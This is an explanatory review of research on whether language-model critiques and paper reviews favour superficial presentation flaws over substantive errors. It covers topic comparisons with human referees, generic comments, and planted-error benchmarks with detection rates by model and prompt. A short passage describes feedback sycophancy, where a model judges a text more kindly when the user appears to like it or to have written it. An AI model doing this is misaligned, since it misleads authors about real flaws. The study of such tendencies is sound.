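# Do language models' critiques favour superficial flaws over substantive errors?

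## What counts as a superficial flaw, and how a preference for it is measured

Teachers use language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to comment on essays, researchers use them to find holes in drafts, and at least one large AI conference has added a model's review to those of its human referees. Developers also use models to critique other models' output, then train models on the resulting comments and scores. A common complaint is that these critiques focus on wording and layout, or give advice that would suit any text, and overlook mistakes that would invalidate the argument. Whether the complaint is right depends a good deal on what "superficial" means and on what one counts.

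Here is an invented paragraph:

> The town library extended its opening hours in March, and the change recieved a warm welcome. Average daily visits, which had in the three months before the extension of the hours been at 412, were in the three months after that extension at 371. Longer hours therefore brought more people into the library.

And here is a critique of it:

> "Recieved" should be "received". The second sentence is hard to follow and repetitive. Otherwise the paragraph is clear and well argued.

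The critique is right about the misspelling and the clumsy sentence, but it praises the argument even though visits fell by a tenth, which refutes the conclusion. The misspelling and the clumsy sentence are presentation flaws, which are faults of wording, grammar, layout or tone that don't affect whether the text's claims are true. The conclusion is a substantive error, meaning a fault of fact, reasoning, method or evidence that weakens or overturns a claim.

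In this report, a critique is a written assessment in which a model names particular faults in a text, and a self-critique is a model's critique of its own text. A model judge scores or ranks texts, with or without a written reason. AI feedback means any critiques, scores or preferences from a model that are used to revise a text or train a model.

### Three meanings of "superficial"

In the most obvious sense, a superficial flaw is a flaw in presentation. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) use "surface-level" this way in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. Their surface edits are too minor to justify retracting a paper. They swap British for American spelling, turn active sentences into passive ones, add small language mistakes, or add extra whitespace and move the tables to the end.

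People also call a comment superficial when it is generic, meaning that it concerns substance but would fit almost any text. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of machine-learning papers for stock phrases, such as requests for "real-world datasets" or for a comparison with more recent work. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) has a five-point rubric that scores a comment on whether the author could tell which part of the paper it addresses and whether it specifies what needs attention there. A generic comment can still be true. *MARG* (2024) gives the example "There is only one baseline for comparison. You should add more." (A baseline is an existing method against which researchers test a new one.) If the paper has only one baseline, the comment is true and perhaps useful, even if writing it took little reading.

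*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses "surface errors" in almost the opposite sense, for local changes in the mathematics such as a flipped sign, a changed index or an altered number. "Surface" here means only that a reader can catch the error within a single equation, however much harm it does. If a profit formula adds costs instead of subtracting them, for example, only one character has changed, but every figure that depends on the formula is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues discard edits that look like mere typos, such as a changed value that the edited paper never uses again. A critic that catches many of their surface errors is therefore doing well on substantive errors, not showing a preference for superficial ones.

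"Severity" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean how glaring an error is or how much depends on it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, grade the errors in their benchmark as subtle, clear or blatant. A wrong sign on a minor term is subtle, and percentages that add up to more than 100 are blatant. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, focus on consequences instead. They have a model list a paper's key claims, insert an error that undermines one of them, and then discard the errors that the same model finds when checking. The errors graded most severe in the first benchmark are therefore easy to see, while the second keeps damaging errors that are hard to see, so you can infer very little about performance on one from a detection rate on the other.

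One scale also mixes the two senses. In the category that Zubeldia and colleagues call general issues, the subtle end includes typos and the blatant end includes an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. If a critic does better towards the blatant end, that may be because the flaws there are more substantive or just because they are more conspicuous.

### Three claims, and why counting comments proves little

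The complaint bundles together three claims that can come apart:

- critics miss substantive errors;
- most of their comments concern presentation;
- their scores react more to presentation than to substance.

People often cite evidence for one measure of preference as evidence for another, but the measures can give very different results. Suppose a text has 10 presentation flaws and 2 substantive errors, and a critic correctly flags 6 of the presentation flaws and 1 of the substantive errors. Six of the critic's seven comments, or 86%, are about presentation. But the detection rate, which is the share of known errors that a critique identifies correctly, is 60% for presentation and 50% for substance, and catching the other substantive error would have reversed the order.

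Most of the imbalance comes from the text being critiqued. Ten of its twelve faults are in presentation, so 83% of a perfect critic's comments would be about presentation. The table also includes that critic and a third that corrects one typo and makes four generic remarks about substance.

| Critic | Presentation flaws found (of 10) | Substantive errors found (of 2) | Generic comments | Share of comments on presentation |
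|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic above | 6 | 1 | 0 | 86% |
| A perfect critic | 10 | 2 | 0 | 83% |
| A vague critic | 1 | 0 | 4 | 20% |

Anyone who counted topics alone would rank the vague critic as by far the most substantial of the three, and it found neither error.

Detection rates are better evidence, but they don't establish what a critic prefers either. Finding a contradiction between the abstract and a table nine pages later takes memory and some arithmetic, so it is harder than finding a misspelling, which is visible in one word. If a critic finds 90% of misspellings and 40% of contradictions, the gap may be due to this difference in difficulty rather than a preference.

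Detection rates also don't measure the quality of the rest of the critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ask which of two critiques of the same faulty program is better: one that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, or one that contains no mistakes but raises only "two minor quibbles". They had human raters mark several qualities separately, including whether a critique caught a particular known bug and whether it left out any "clear and severe" issue (an issue must be severe in both senses to qualify). But one of their questions groups nitpicks, which are real but minor faults, with invented bugs, which are false positives. The two should be separated here, because only nitpicks are evidence of a preference for superficial flaws.

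### Find, select, weigh, tell

To critique a text, a model has to find an error, decide that it is worth mentioning, weigh it in any score or overall verdict, and explain it clearly enough for the author to understand. These four steps describe the task, and the model may do them all at once internally.

The library critique could have gone wrong at any of them. The model may never have compared 412 with 371, or it may have compared them but taken the request as one for proofreading and commented only on spelling. It could also have named the contradiction and still given the paragraph nine out of ten, or mentioned it only as a suggestion that the author "might like to double-check the figures". These failures look much the same to a reader but need different fixes.

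A preference for superficial flaws may also reflect sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want at the expense of accuracy. In feedback sycophancy, a model judges a text more kindly when the user appears to like it or to have written it. This could plausibly affect which flaws the model mentions, how serious it considers an error and how bluntly it describes one. It is a poor explanation when a model misses an arithmetic error because it cannot do the subtraction. The test for feedback sycophancy is to keep the text fixed and change what the user says about it, since a critique that lists typos is not in itself evidence of sycophancy.

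### Four ways to measure it

Researchers compare the topics that models and humans raise in reviews of the same papers. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) sorts remarks by whether they concern novelty, impact, validity or clarity. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports the gap between models and human reviewers, in percentage points, for each of 19 finer topics.

A variant tests for generic comments. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) swapped the model's feedback between papers from the same journal and category, then checked whether its overlap with the human comments fell. If the feedback fit every paper equally well, the swap would not reduce the overlap. *Reviewer2* (2024) measures specificity by taking the similarity between a generated review and the closest human review of the same paper, then subtracting its average similarity to human reviews of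 other papers. A larger difference indicates a more specific review, but a specific comment can still be superficial, such as "there is a typo on page four".

This design can show what models emphasise relative to referees, but not which of them is right. A remark classified as being about validity may be wrong, and the comparison cannot reveal a real error that both missed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, rejects human review as a gold standard because its quality varies so widely. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that people who evaluate reviews can also favour style over substance, in which case their judgements would have the same bias they are used to measure.

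**Planted errors.** Researchers insert an error into a text, so they know what a critic should find, and check whether the critique reports it. Zubeldia and colleagues review four copies of each paper: one untouched, and three that each carry one error in citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues. A program rejects any edit that leaves the text unchanged or stops the document from compiling. A panel of three models from different companies then votes on whether the review caught each error. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a system cannot look up an artificial error online, so a catch reflects the system's own ability. Researchers can also plant an error by removing something, which the critic then has to notice is missing. Litvak's deletions included a sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

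The instruction given to the model affects which steps such a test covers. Xi and colleagues tell the model to look for errors and return up to ten passages in order of importance, which mostly tests whether it can find errors and partly whether it can rank them. Zubeldia and colleagues ask only for a referee report in their simplest prompt, so the model must also choose to mention the error. *ProReviewer* (2026) counts an error as detected only if the review lists it among the paper's weaknesses. An error that the system wrote in its working log and then dropped counts as a miss, the same as one it never found.

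Planting errors is the cleanest way to measure detection rates, but it is less certain how well those rates apply to real texts. Litvak notes that planted errors may differ in kind from real ones, and that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. Nguyen and colleagues are concerned that models wrote both the errors and the reviews. If models tend to plant mistakes that models notice, the measured detection rate will be too high.

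False positives have to be measured separately, because when a critic flags a passage that nobody altered, someone has to check whether it has found a genuine mistake that was already there. Litvak did not measure false positives, but Zubeldia and colleagues use the untouched copies to do so. A benchmark that contains only substantive errors can show that critics miss them, but not that critics favour something else. Measuring a preference requires text that also contains a known number of presentation flaws.

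Dycke and Gurevych come closest to testing the preference directly. They edit a paper so that its logic breaks, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause or adding a result that no experiment supports. They make other copies with only the surface edits described earlier. They compare the review of each copy with the review of the original, looking at the number of remarks about the soundness of the research, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. A good reviewer should react to the broken logic and ignore the surface edits. Since the copies are otherwise the same, a difference that holds on average across many papers must come from the edits.

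However, an average does not show how individual reviews changed. If a model replaces its usual remark about missing experiments with one about the planted contradiction, the count of soundness remarks stays the same and the design records no reaction. Dycke and Gurevych checked their measures with a simulated reviewer that names the planted flaw and lowers the score, but that reviewer adds its remark to an existing review without removing another. They argue that a system that shows no reaction under these controlled conditions will also fail on real papers, while a reaction would not guarantee success there. The second claim seems right, but the first holds only if a reaction would have shown up in the counts.

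**Changes in score.** The simplest design makes the same kind of edit and records only the score. This is the natural way to test the claim about scores, and the only way when a model judge gives no reasons. But a lower score does not show that the judge detected the error, since something else in the edited passage may have lowered it. An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because the written critique may name the error without the score reflecting it. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) reduces this ambiguity by examining contribution, soundness and presentation separately. Cutting material from the description of the method should lower the soundness score but not the presentation score.

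The size of the flaws is the harder problem, and it affects paired versions as well. It is unclear how many misspellings equal one false conclusion. Dycke and Gurevych keep the amount of altered text roughly comparable between the two kinds of edit, which is sensible, but changing a single word can reverse a finding, which a thousand misplaced spaces cannot do. If twenty misspellings and one false conclusion each lower a paper's score by one point, whether that is a bias depends on how much each should have lowered it, which the experiment cannot determine.

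## What models' critiques comment on

Models' reviews comment mainly on experiments and methods, which contradicts the claim that most of their comments concern presentation. This is the easiest part of the complaint to check, because it only requires sorting comments by topic. Researchers have done this mostly with reviews of machine-learning papers, since several conferences in that field publish their human reviews, which can be compared with the models' reviews. In two of these comparisons, the human referees commented more on clarity and wording than the models did.

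### Mostly experiments and methods

*Mind the Blind Spots* has the most detailed comparison. It sampled about 680 papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected between 2021 and 2024. The main sample excludes accepted papers because the conference's website has only their final versions, in which the flaws that referees pointed out may already have been fixed. Eight models from 2024 or January 2025 reviewed the same papers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The prompt asked for a "critical, focused, and constructive" review for a top AI conference, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and a final judgement.

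Another model, o3-mini, then gave each strength or weakness two labels. The target is the part of the paper the comment is about: the problem, prior research, method, theory, experiments, conclusion, or the paper as a whole. The aspect is the quality the comment judges, which can be validity, novelty, clarity, impact or nothing in particular. For example, "The experiments omit the strongest existing method" has experiments as its target and validity as its aspect. o3-mini's labels agreed well with those of the researchers, who had labelled 327 comments by hand. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for targets and 0.79 for aspects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

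Experts and models both criticised validity more than any other aspect of a paper, and both criticised experiments more often than methods. But the models focused on validity much more than the experts did, whose comments were spread more evenly across aspects. The difference was most striking for novelty. Experts often praised papers for being new, and they criticised others for a lack of novelty, which the models rarely did. The models also said less than the experts about whether a paper dealt properly with prior research. A model's size and capacity for extended reasoning made little difference to this pattern.

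The researchers also checked whether models and experts raised the same topics about the same paper. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a model's labels that the experts also used for that paper) with recall (the share of the experts' labels that the model also used). The average was 0.77 for validity but only 0.13 for novelty among weaknesses. When both target and aspect had to match, no off-the-shelf model scored above 0.37, and that score is based only on the labels, not on what the comments say.

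Clarity was not the most common weakness in the models' reviews, as it would have been if they had commented mostly on style. This is despite the label's breadth, since it covers ambiguous descriptions of a method and misleading claims as well as awkward prose. The way the researchers compiled the experts' criticisms makes the result more convincing. They started from each paper's meta-review, in which a senior referee summarises the reviews and justifies the decision, and had a model add details from the individual reviews. Spelling and layout rarely determine whether a paper is accepted, so few remarks about them would remain among the experts' criticisms, whereas nothing filtered them out of the models' reviews. A focus on style should therefore have been easy to see in the models' reviews, but they stood out for how much they commented on validity.

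The same filter may exaggerate the gap on novelty, though, because lack of novelty is a natural reason to reject a paper and the main sample contains only rejections. But the models also mostly criticised the validity of the experiments in the originally submitted versions of 40 accepted papers. The prompt also contained only the paper, and a reviewer has to know about earlier work to say that an idea isn't new. The gap may therefore reflect what the models knew about the literature more than what they prefer to comment on.

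Models also made about the same number of points whatever the paper, averaging 7.9 against the experts' 5.4, and split them about equally between strengths and weaknesses. The experts listed roughly two weaknesses for every strength, as you would expect for rejected papers. The prompt probably explains at least some of this, since its template had three blank bullet points under "strengths" and three under "weaknesses". The Llama models followed it closely, averaging 3.17 strengths and 3.15 weaknesses, but o1-mini averaged just over five of each, so the template can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, a fixed quota is a bad policy for a critic, who then has to add filler when a paper has one fatal flaw and leave out several serious flaws when it has nine.

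When the researchers trained GPT-4o on expert reviews, the mix of topics in its reviews became much closer to the experts'. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixes, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.082 to 0.022, and the trained model criticised missing novelty about as often as the experts did. But overall it was no better at raising the right topic about the right paper. Its F1 score for matching target and aspect on individual papers fell from 0.35 to 0.31.

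These findings all concern critiques of research papers. Student essays have no baselines to ask for and usually have far more language mistakes per page than conference submissions, so a model with the same tendencies could produce a very different mix of comments when marking essays.

### Comments that would fit most papers

A remark about validity can still be superficial if it is generic. The labelling guide in *Mind the Blind Spots* classifies "the scope of experiment is too narrow" as a remark about validity. A referee could write that about most papers in the field without reading them, and it would get the same aspect label as a remark that identifies an error in a proof.

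Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, examined this problem sentence by sentence, using GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Each model reviewed the same 20 papers on language processing, half accepted and half rejected, producing 60 reviews. The prompt included ICLR's reviewing guidelines and examples of human reviews. Experienced researchers then marked each sentence as deficient if it got the paper wrong, offered no constructive feedback, was purely subjective, or criticised without evidence. The researchers who marked the models' reviews were not told that a model had written them.

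Annotators marked 14% of the models' sentences as deficient, against 6% of the sentences in 380 human reviews of a larger set of papers. Of the models' deficient sentences, 30% were requests for something outside the paper's scope, such as additional tasks or tests in languages other than English, compared with 4% of the humans'. Superficial comments made up 9% of the models' deficient sentences and 3% of the humans'. The humans' deficient sentences more often came from misunderstanding the paper or overlooking something already in it.

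Those percentages are shares of very different totals, however. Misunderstandings account for about 1.4% of all sentences from both models and human referees, while out-of-scope requests account for 4.3% of the models' sentences and 0.3% of the referees'. So the models misread papers about as often as the referees did, and the largest single difference was how much more often they asked for extra work. The per-sentence rates also weaken one of the paper's inferences. Du and colleagues argue that models make far fewer inexpert statements because their comments are too vague to contain expert-level mistakes, but such statements make up 0.9% of the models' sentences and 1.1% of the referees', so there is little difference to explain.

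Better evidence that the comments were generic comes from comparing good papers with weaker ones. Human reviews of rejected papers contained more deficient sentences than reviews of accepted ones (7.4% against 5.3%), perhaps because referees who want to reject a paper raise more objections. The models' reviews showed the opposite pattern, with 10.1% for rejected papers and 17.7% for accepted ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the models made the same criticisms of every paper, and that such criticisms are more likely to be wrong about a good paper. For example, a model that recommends more experiments for every paper will usually be wrong about a thorough one.

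Du and colleagues also measured repetition directly. They took one review per paper from each source and gave every sentence the score

$$\log\frac{n}{O}\times\log\frac{m}{R}$$

where *n* is the number of sentences in the review and *O* is roughly how many of them resemble the sentence in question. *m* is the number of reviews, and *R* is roughly how many of those contain a sentence like it. They then averaged the scores within each review, and averaged the results across reviews. If nearly the same sentence turns up in every review, *R* is close to *m*, the second logarithm is close to zero, and the sentence adds almost nothing to the average. Human reviews scored 6.0, Claude 4.1, Gemini 3.8 and GPT-4 3.3, so the models reused a good deal more of their material.

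The models' scores dropped most sharply in the section on clarity, because they praised the writing of all 20 papers, including 3 whose writing both the human referees and the meta-reviewer had found unclear. The models of 2024 missed serious presentation problems too, which is almost the reverse of the usual complaint that models focus on presentation at the expense of substance.

The study is small, and the experts accepted 86% of the models' sentences. But it is consistent with the comparison of topics. Suppose a model tells almost every author to test on more datasets and compare with stronger baselines. These comments will seem to focus on experimental validity when they are sorted by topic, but an expert who reads them one at a time will find that they don't engage with the paper.

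In *Mind the Blind Spots*, the GPT and Llama models commented on a paper's experiments in 89% to 99% of the cases where the experts had. When the models commented on experiments, the experts had done so only about 55% of the time, and this figure was nearly identical for all eight models. A program that commented on the experiments in every review without reading anything would produce a similar pattern. Its recall would be 100%, and its precision would be the share of papers whose experiments the experts had commented on. Good agreement on this topic therefore requires very little reading, though this doesn't prove that the models' comments were empty, since most machine-learning papers do have experiments worth discussing.

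Generic comments can still help authors. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* found that 57% of 308 researchers rated GPT-4's feedback as helpful and 82% preferred it to at least some human reviews, according to Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*. A reminder to add an ablation study (an experiment that removes one component of a method to see whether it matters) can help someone who forgot to run one, but it is much less help to an editor who has to decide whether the paper is sound.

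Using several models would do little to reduce the repetition, at least with the models of 2024. Du and colleagues found that reviews of the same paper by two different models scored 70 to 71 on a measure of textual similarity that runs to 100, whereas reviews by two humans scored 59. The repetition matters more now that conferences have begun to use models on a large scale. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, every submission to the main track of AAAI 2026 received a clearly labelled AI review. If the system behind such reviews overuses a particular criticism, authors across the field will receive it at the same time.

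### Newer models

A newer model also emphasised experiments. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences of 2022 and 2023, telling it to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths, and grouped the comments by topic. GPT-5-mini concentrated on empirical rigour and technical implementation, while the human referees put more emphasis on the novelty of the study's design and the clarity of its presentation. Zhu and colleagues call the difference moderate. The human reviews had been public for more than two years when OpenAI released the model, so its training data may have included some of them. The researchers asked the model whether it had seen each paper and discarded the reviews of those it said it had, but models can't reliably identify what they were trained on. Any such exposure would probably have made the model's reviews more like the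 human ones, so it can't easily explain the difference.

The most recent models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had each model review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The papers were matched by subject and split equally between those rejected, accepted as posters and accepted as talks. The researchers used an algorithm to group every stated weakness by meaning, and named the groups only after reading them. Only one of the 14 resulting themes was about writing and presentation.

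The models complained more often than the humans about missing or weak baselines, and less often about computing costs. The most common themes overall included weak theoretical analysis, doubtful benchmarks or metrics, and limited novelty of the method. The prompt, which borrowed from ICLR's instructions, explicitly asked whether the findings were novel and whether the paper was well placed in the literature. But the ranking pools human and model comments, so it doesn't show whether the models had begun to criticise novelty as often as referees do.

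The themes are somewhat muddled, because some describe a type of fault, such as too few ablation studies, and others describe a subfield, such as reward design in reinforcement learning. The method also can't distinguish a generic request to "compare with more baselines" from a comment that names the one existing method that would have beaten the paper's own, which may be the most valuable sentence in the review. Web search was switched off here, so a model would struggle to name such a method if it was recent.

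*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* compares GPT-5 and two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, with human referees on 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, using the versions that the referees had read. On an automatic measure of how general a text is, where lower scores mean finer detail, reviews of the ICLR papers averaged 68 for the humans, 70 for Llama and Qwen, and 61 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also referred to particular figures, tables, sections and equations much more often than the humans did, while Llama rarely did so. The earlier finding that models are vaguer than referees therefore doesn't hold for GPT-5, at least on these measures.

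The models' requests remained much the same. They attached a recommendation to nearly every weakness (97% to 100%, against 69% for the human referees) and more often recommended further experiments or analyses. The referees more often asked authors to clarify something or revise the text. On this measure, the referees seem more concerned with wording than the models do, although a request for clarification can be a polite way to say that an argument doesn't follow.

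The researchers also had GPT-5.5 break every review into separate concerns and grade how serious each one was. They then checked what share of the humans' concerns each model had raised as well:

| Seriousness of the human concern | Number of concerns | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 514 | 46% | 22% | 26% |
| Recommended | 1,536 | 34% | 23% | 22% |
| Minor | 382 | 12% | 1% | 2% |

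GPT-5 raised nearly half of the concerns graded essential and about an eighth of those graded minor. If models favoured superficial flaws, you might expect it to have raised a larger share of the minor concerns than of the essential ones.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. A paper has many small flaws, and two reviewers who each mention three will seldom pick the same three, so we should expect low overlap on minor points between any two reviewers. The breakdown by seriousness doesn't include how often one human repeats another's minor concerns, which would show whether the model's overlap is unusually low. The table also leaves out the concerns that only the model raised, so GPT-5 could match half of the essential points and still fill the rest of its review with trivia. A loose remark may also count as a match for a precise one. If a referee shows that a missing comparison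 undermines the paper's main claim, a model that routinely asks for more comparisons may get credit for an essential concern.

GPT-5's reviews of the ICLR papers were also much longer than the human ones, averaging about 3,400 words compared with about 450. A typical GPT-5 review contained 36 separate concerns, and a typical human review contained 11. GPT-5 covered more of the referees' concerns than a single referee did, but it was about level with the humans once the researchers adjusted for the number of weaknesses each reviewer listed.

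The adjustment takes as many weaknesses from the model's review as that paper's referees raised on average, and averages the result over every possible selection of that size. This is equivalent to picking the model's comments at random, so a review that lists the fatal flaw first scores the same as one that lists it 30th. The order matters to an author who has to read all 36 comments. Some people who complain that current models are superficial may have received a review that contained the crucial objection among three dozen others that looked equally serious.

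## How often models find serious errors planted in a text

In tests from 2026, GPT-5.5 found between 60% and 81% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, depending on the benchmark and the prompt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found as few as 11%. Models therefore miss substantive errors, often a large share of them, but they don't consistently miss big errors more than small ones. With more specific instructions, they find many of the errors they otherwise miss.

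### From an altered paper to a detection rate

Zubeldia and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning. The papers appeared after every tested model's training cutoff, so no model could have memorised the correct versions.

A model created each error by editing a single passage, after being told what type of error to make and how severe it should be. For example, a paper about star formation gave its sample size as about 290,000 galaxies in both the abstract and the body, and the model changed the number in the body to 29,000. In another paper, an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays became a lower limit, and in a third, a sum became a product.

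The system under test then reviewed the altered paper. Each copy contained four planted errors. Whether a system found a given error did not measurably depend on the severity of the other three, so blatant errors did not appear to distract systems from subtle ones.

Next, a panel of three models decided whether each review mentioned the error. For example, "the abstract gives a sample ten times larger than the one in the text" clearly mentions it, while "the sample needs a fuller description" does not. The panel was unanimous at the first vote in 93.5% of cases. One of the researchers also judged 132 of the decisions without seeing the votes, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had counted the error as caught and the researcher disagreed, so the detection rates may be slightly too high. However, this check covered only one paper.

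Other benchmarks match comments to errors differently. Nguyen and colleagues require a comment to quote the altered passage and explain the planted error. Xi and colleagues also accept a comment if the passage it points to overlaps enough with the altered text, so a model can get credit for locating an error that it explains wrongly.

A critic could detect every planted error by objecting to every sentence, so the detection rate needs to be read alongside the false-positive rate, which Zubeldia and colleagues measured on the unaltered copies. They extracted the clear-cut complaints from the reviews of those copies, then checked arithmetic by running code, mathematics with computer algebra, and the rest with panels of models. The false-positive rate is the share of these complaints that were clearly wrong.

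### The model and its instructions

The twelve systems included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with two prompts. One was a single sentence that asked for a referee report. The other explained in 5,946 words how to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency. Zubeldia and colleagues later added a 471-word prompt that named the same four kinds of check with a brief example of each. They also gave all three prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download papers.

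| Reviewer | Papers | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 61% | 69% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 64% | 76% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 37% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 44% | 66% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 12% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 11% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 29% | 53% | 61% |
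| Claude Code | Machine learning | 34% | 67% | 73% |

With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found at least five times as many errors as Gemini. People who disagree about how well AI finds important errors may therefore be using different models.

Gemini planted the errors in the machine-learning papers itself, and with the one-sentence prompt it found 11% of them. This somewhat eases the worry that models plant errors they can easily detect, although other models may have detected these easily.

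In most rows, the 471-word prompt produced most of the improvement. So the models benefited more from being told what to check than from detailed advice on how to check it. Many of the misses under the one-sentence prompt therefore can't be due to a lack of ability, though these figures don't show whether the model never looked for an error or noticed it and left it out. The comparison favours the longer prompts a little, because they name the categories the planted errors came from. But an author can ask for the same four checks without knowing what is wrong with a draft.

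The Claude Code results are the clearest evidence that the prompt affects detection, since the model and tools stayed the same. The longest prompt raised the detection rate by 32 percentage points on astrophysics and 39 on machine learning. With the one-sentence prompt, the agent read the paper and replied without running any code, and it found fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did in a single call without tools. With the longest prompt, it wrote and ran 21 substantial scripts over the astrophysics papers and found 91% of their numerical errors.

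Even then, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper to check whether it supported the claim, and it found only 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers. Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewing system, retrieves cited papers automatically and found 47%. This advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, where Claude Code found 60% and Skepthical 53%. A well-read person could reject more of the citation errors there from memory, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, and the models' knowledge of that literature also seemed better.

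Skepthical found 71% of all the astrophysics errors and 77% of the machine-learning ones, only slightly more than GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt, which found 69% and 76%. For these kinds of error, an author can get most of the benefit of a purpose-built system by giving a model a short list of things to check.

### Typos, contradictions and flipped signs

These totals show that critics miss errors, but not whether they miss serious ones while catching trivial ones. The general issues in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because they range from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the body. The table gives the average detection rate across the systems that found more than a handful of errors, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

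| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% / 22% | 13% / 31% | 24% / 52% |
| Numbers | 54% / 57% | 59% / 70% | 72% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 55% | 40% / 59% | 59% / 64% |
| General issues | 54% / 71% | 41% / 45% | 69% / 81% |

Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that detection rises with severity in every capable system, and in every row of their results, detection is higher for blatant errors than for subtle ones. Among general issues, the systems reported the worst contradictions more often than typos, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their critiques favoured superficial flaws. In one of those contradictions, an abstract said that the resources a method needed grew steeply with the size of the problem, when the paper's main selling point was that they barely grew.

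The middle level fits the complaint better. It contains errors such as a method that doesn't match the results, or a sentence citing "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere in the paper. The systems found these errors less often than typos, by 12 points in astrophysics and 26 in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues explain that typos are easier to spot. To catch invented evidence, you have to search the whole paper and notice that the evidence is missing.

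Severity here means how glaring an error is, so the rise in detection towards the blatant end doesn't show that critics prioritise important errors. Each cell for general issues is based on only 15 planted errors, so one or two unusually easy ones could shift it by several points. A referee may also notice a typo without reporting it, in which case the true gap in noticing typos and mid-level errors is larger than the table suggests.

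The prompt also changed which kinds of error a model found. With the one-sentence prompt, Gemini found 27% of the general issues in the astrophysics papers, 13% of the numerical errors and 2% of the mathematical ones, so those reviews could fairly be called superficial. With the 471-word prompt, it found 41% of the mathematical errors and only 11% of the general issues. A fixed preference for easy faults would not reverse when the prompt changed, so Gemini's apparent superficiality seems to come largely from its default for what a referee report should contain.

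Nguyen and colleagues compared local errors with broader ones more directly. They planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields, and ran the most expensive models on 24 of those papers. The errors included local changes to equations, which they call surface errors, and broader problems: false claims, broken reasoning in proofs, and flawed experiments, for example where a paper was changed to report only its best-performing run. They tested GPT-5.5 with one prompt and as part of OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. They also tested a second open-source system called coarse and a commercial one called Reviewer3.

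| System | Flawed experiments | False claims | Broken reasoning | Local mathematical edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one prompt | 67% | 67% | 60% | 46% |
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 85% | 83% | 70% | 47% |
| 'coarse with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26% | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| Reviewer3 | 35% | 28% | 10% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the small edits to equations but caught most of the false claims and flawed experiments. This is the opposite of what we would expect if it tended to notice small errors and overlook large ones. OpenAIReview's passage-by-passage reading helped considerably with the broader errors but hardly helped with the equations.

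One explanation is that the broader errors are often easier to recognise than they sound. Nguyen and colleagues' examples include the claims that a higher mean squared error indicates better predictions and that a p-value of 0.20 is strong evidence against the null hypothesis. Anyone who has taken a statistics course can reject either claim without reading the rest of the paper, but a shifted index may look normal until you work through the derivation. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the models with their reasoning mode off, which probably hurts most where the critic has to calculate. In the other benchmark, GPT-5.5 found 74% to 78% of the mathematical errors with a one-sentence prompt, although a third of those errors were blatant.

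The result for broken reasoning is the least certain, because only papers in mathematics and computational complexity contained such errors, and the paper's introduction gives different figures for them. The breakdown by error type for four cheaper models on all 74 papers can't be right as printed, since the rate for every type is higher than the overall rate. For OpenAIReview, the successes add up to the overall total, but 970 of the misses don't appear under any type. This breakdown shows the opposite pattern, with several kinds of local edit found more often than false claims. Until someone corrects it, the evidence that local edits are harder to find comes from the 24 papers.

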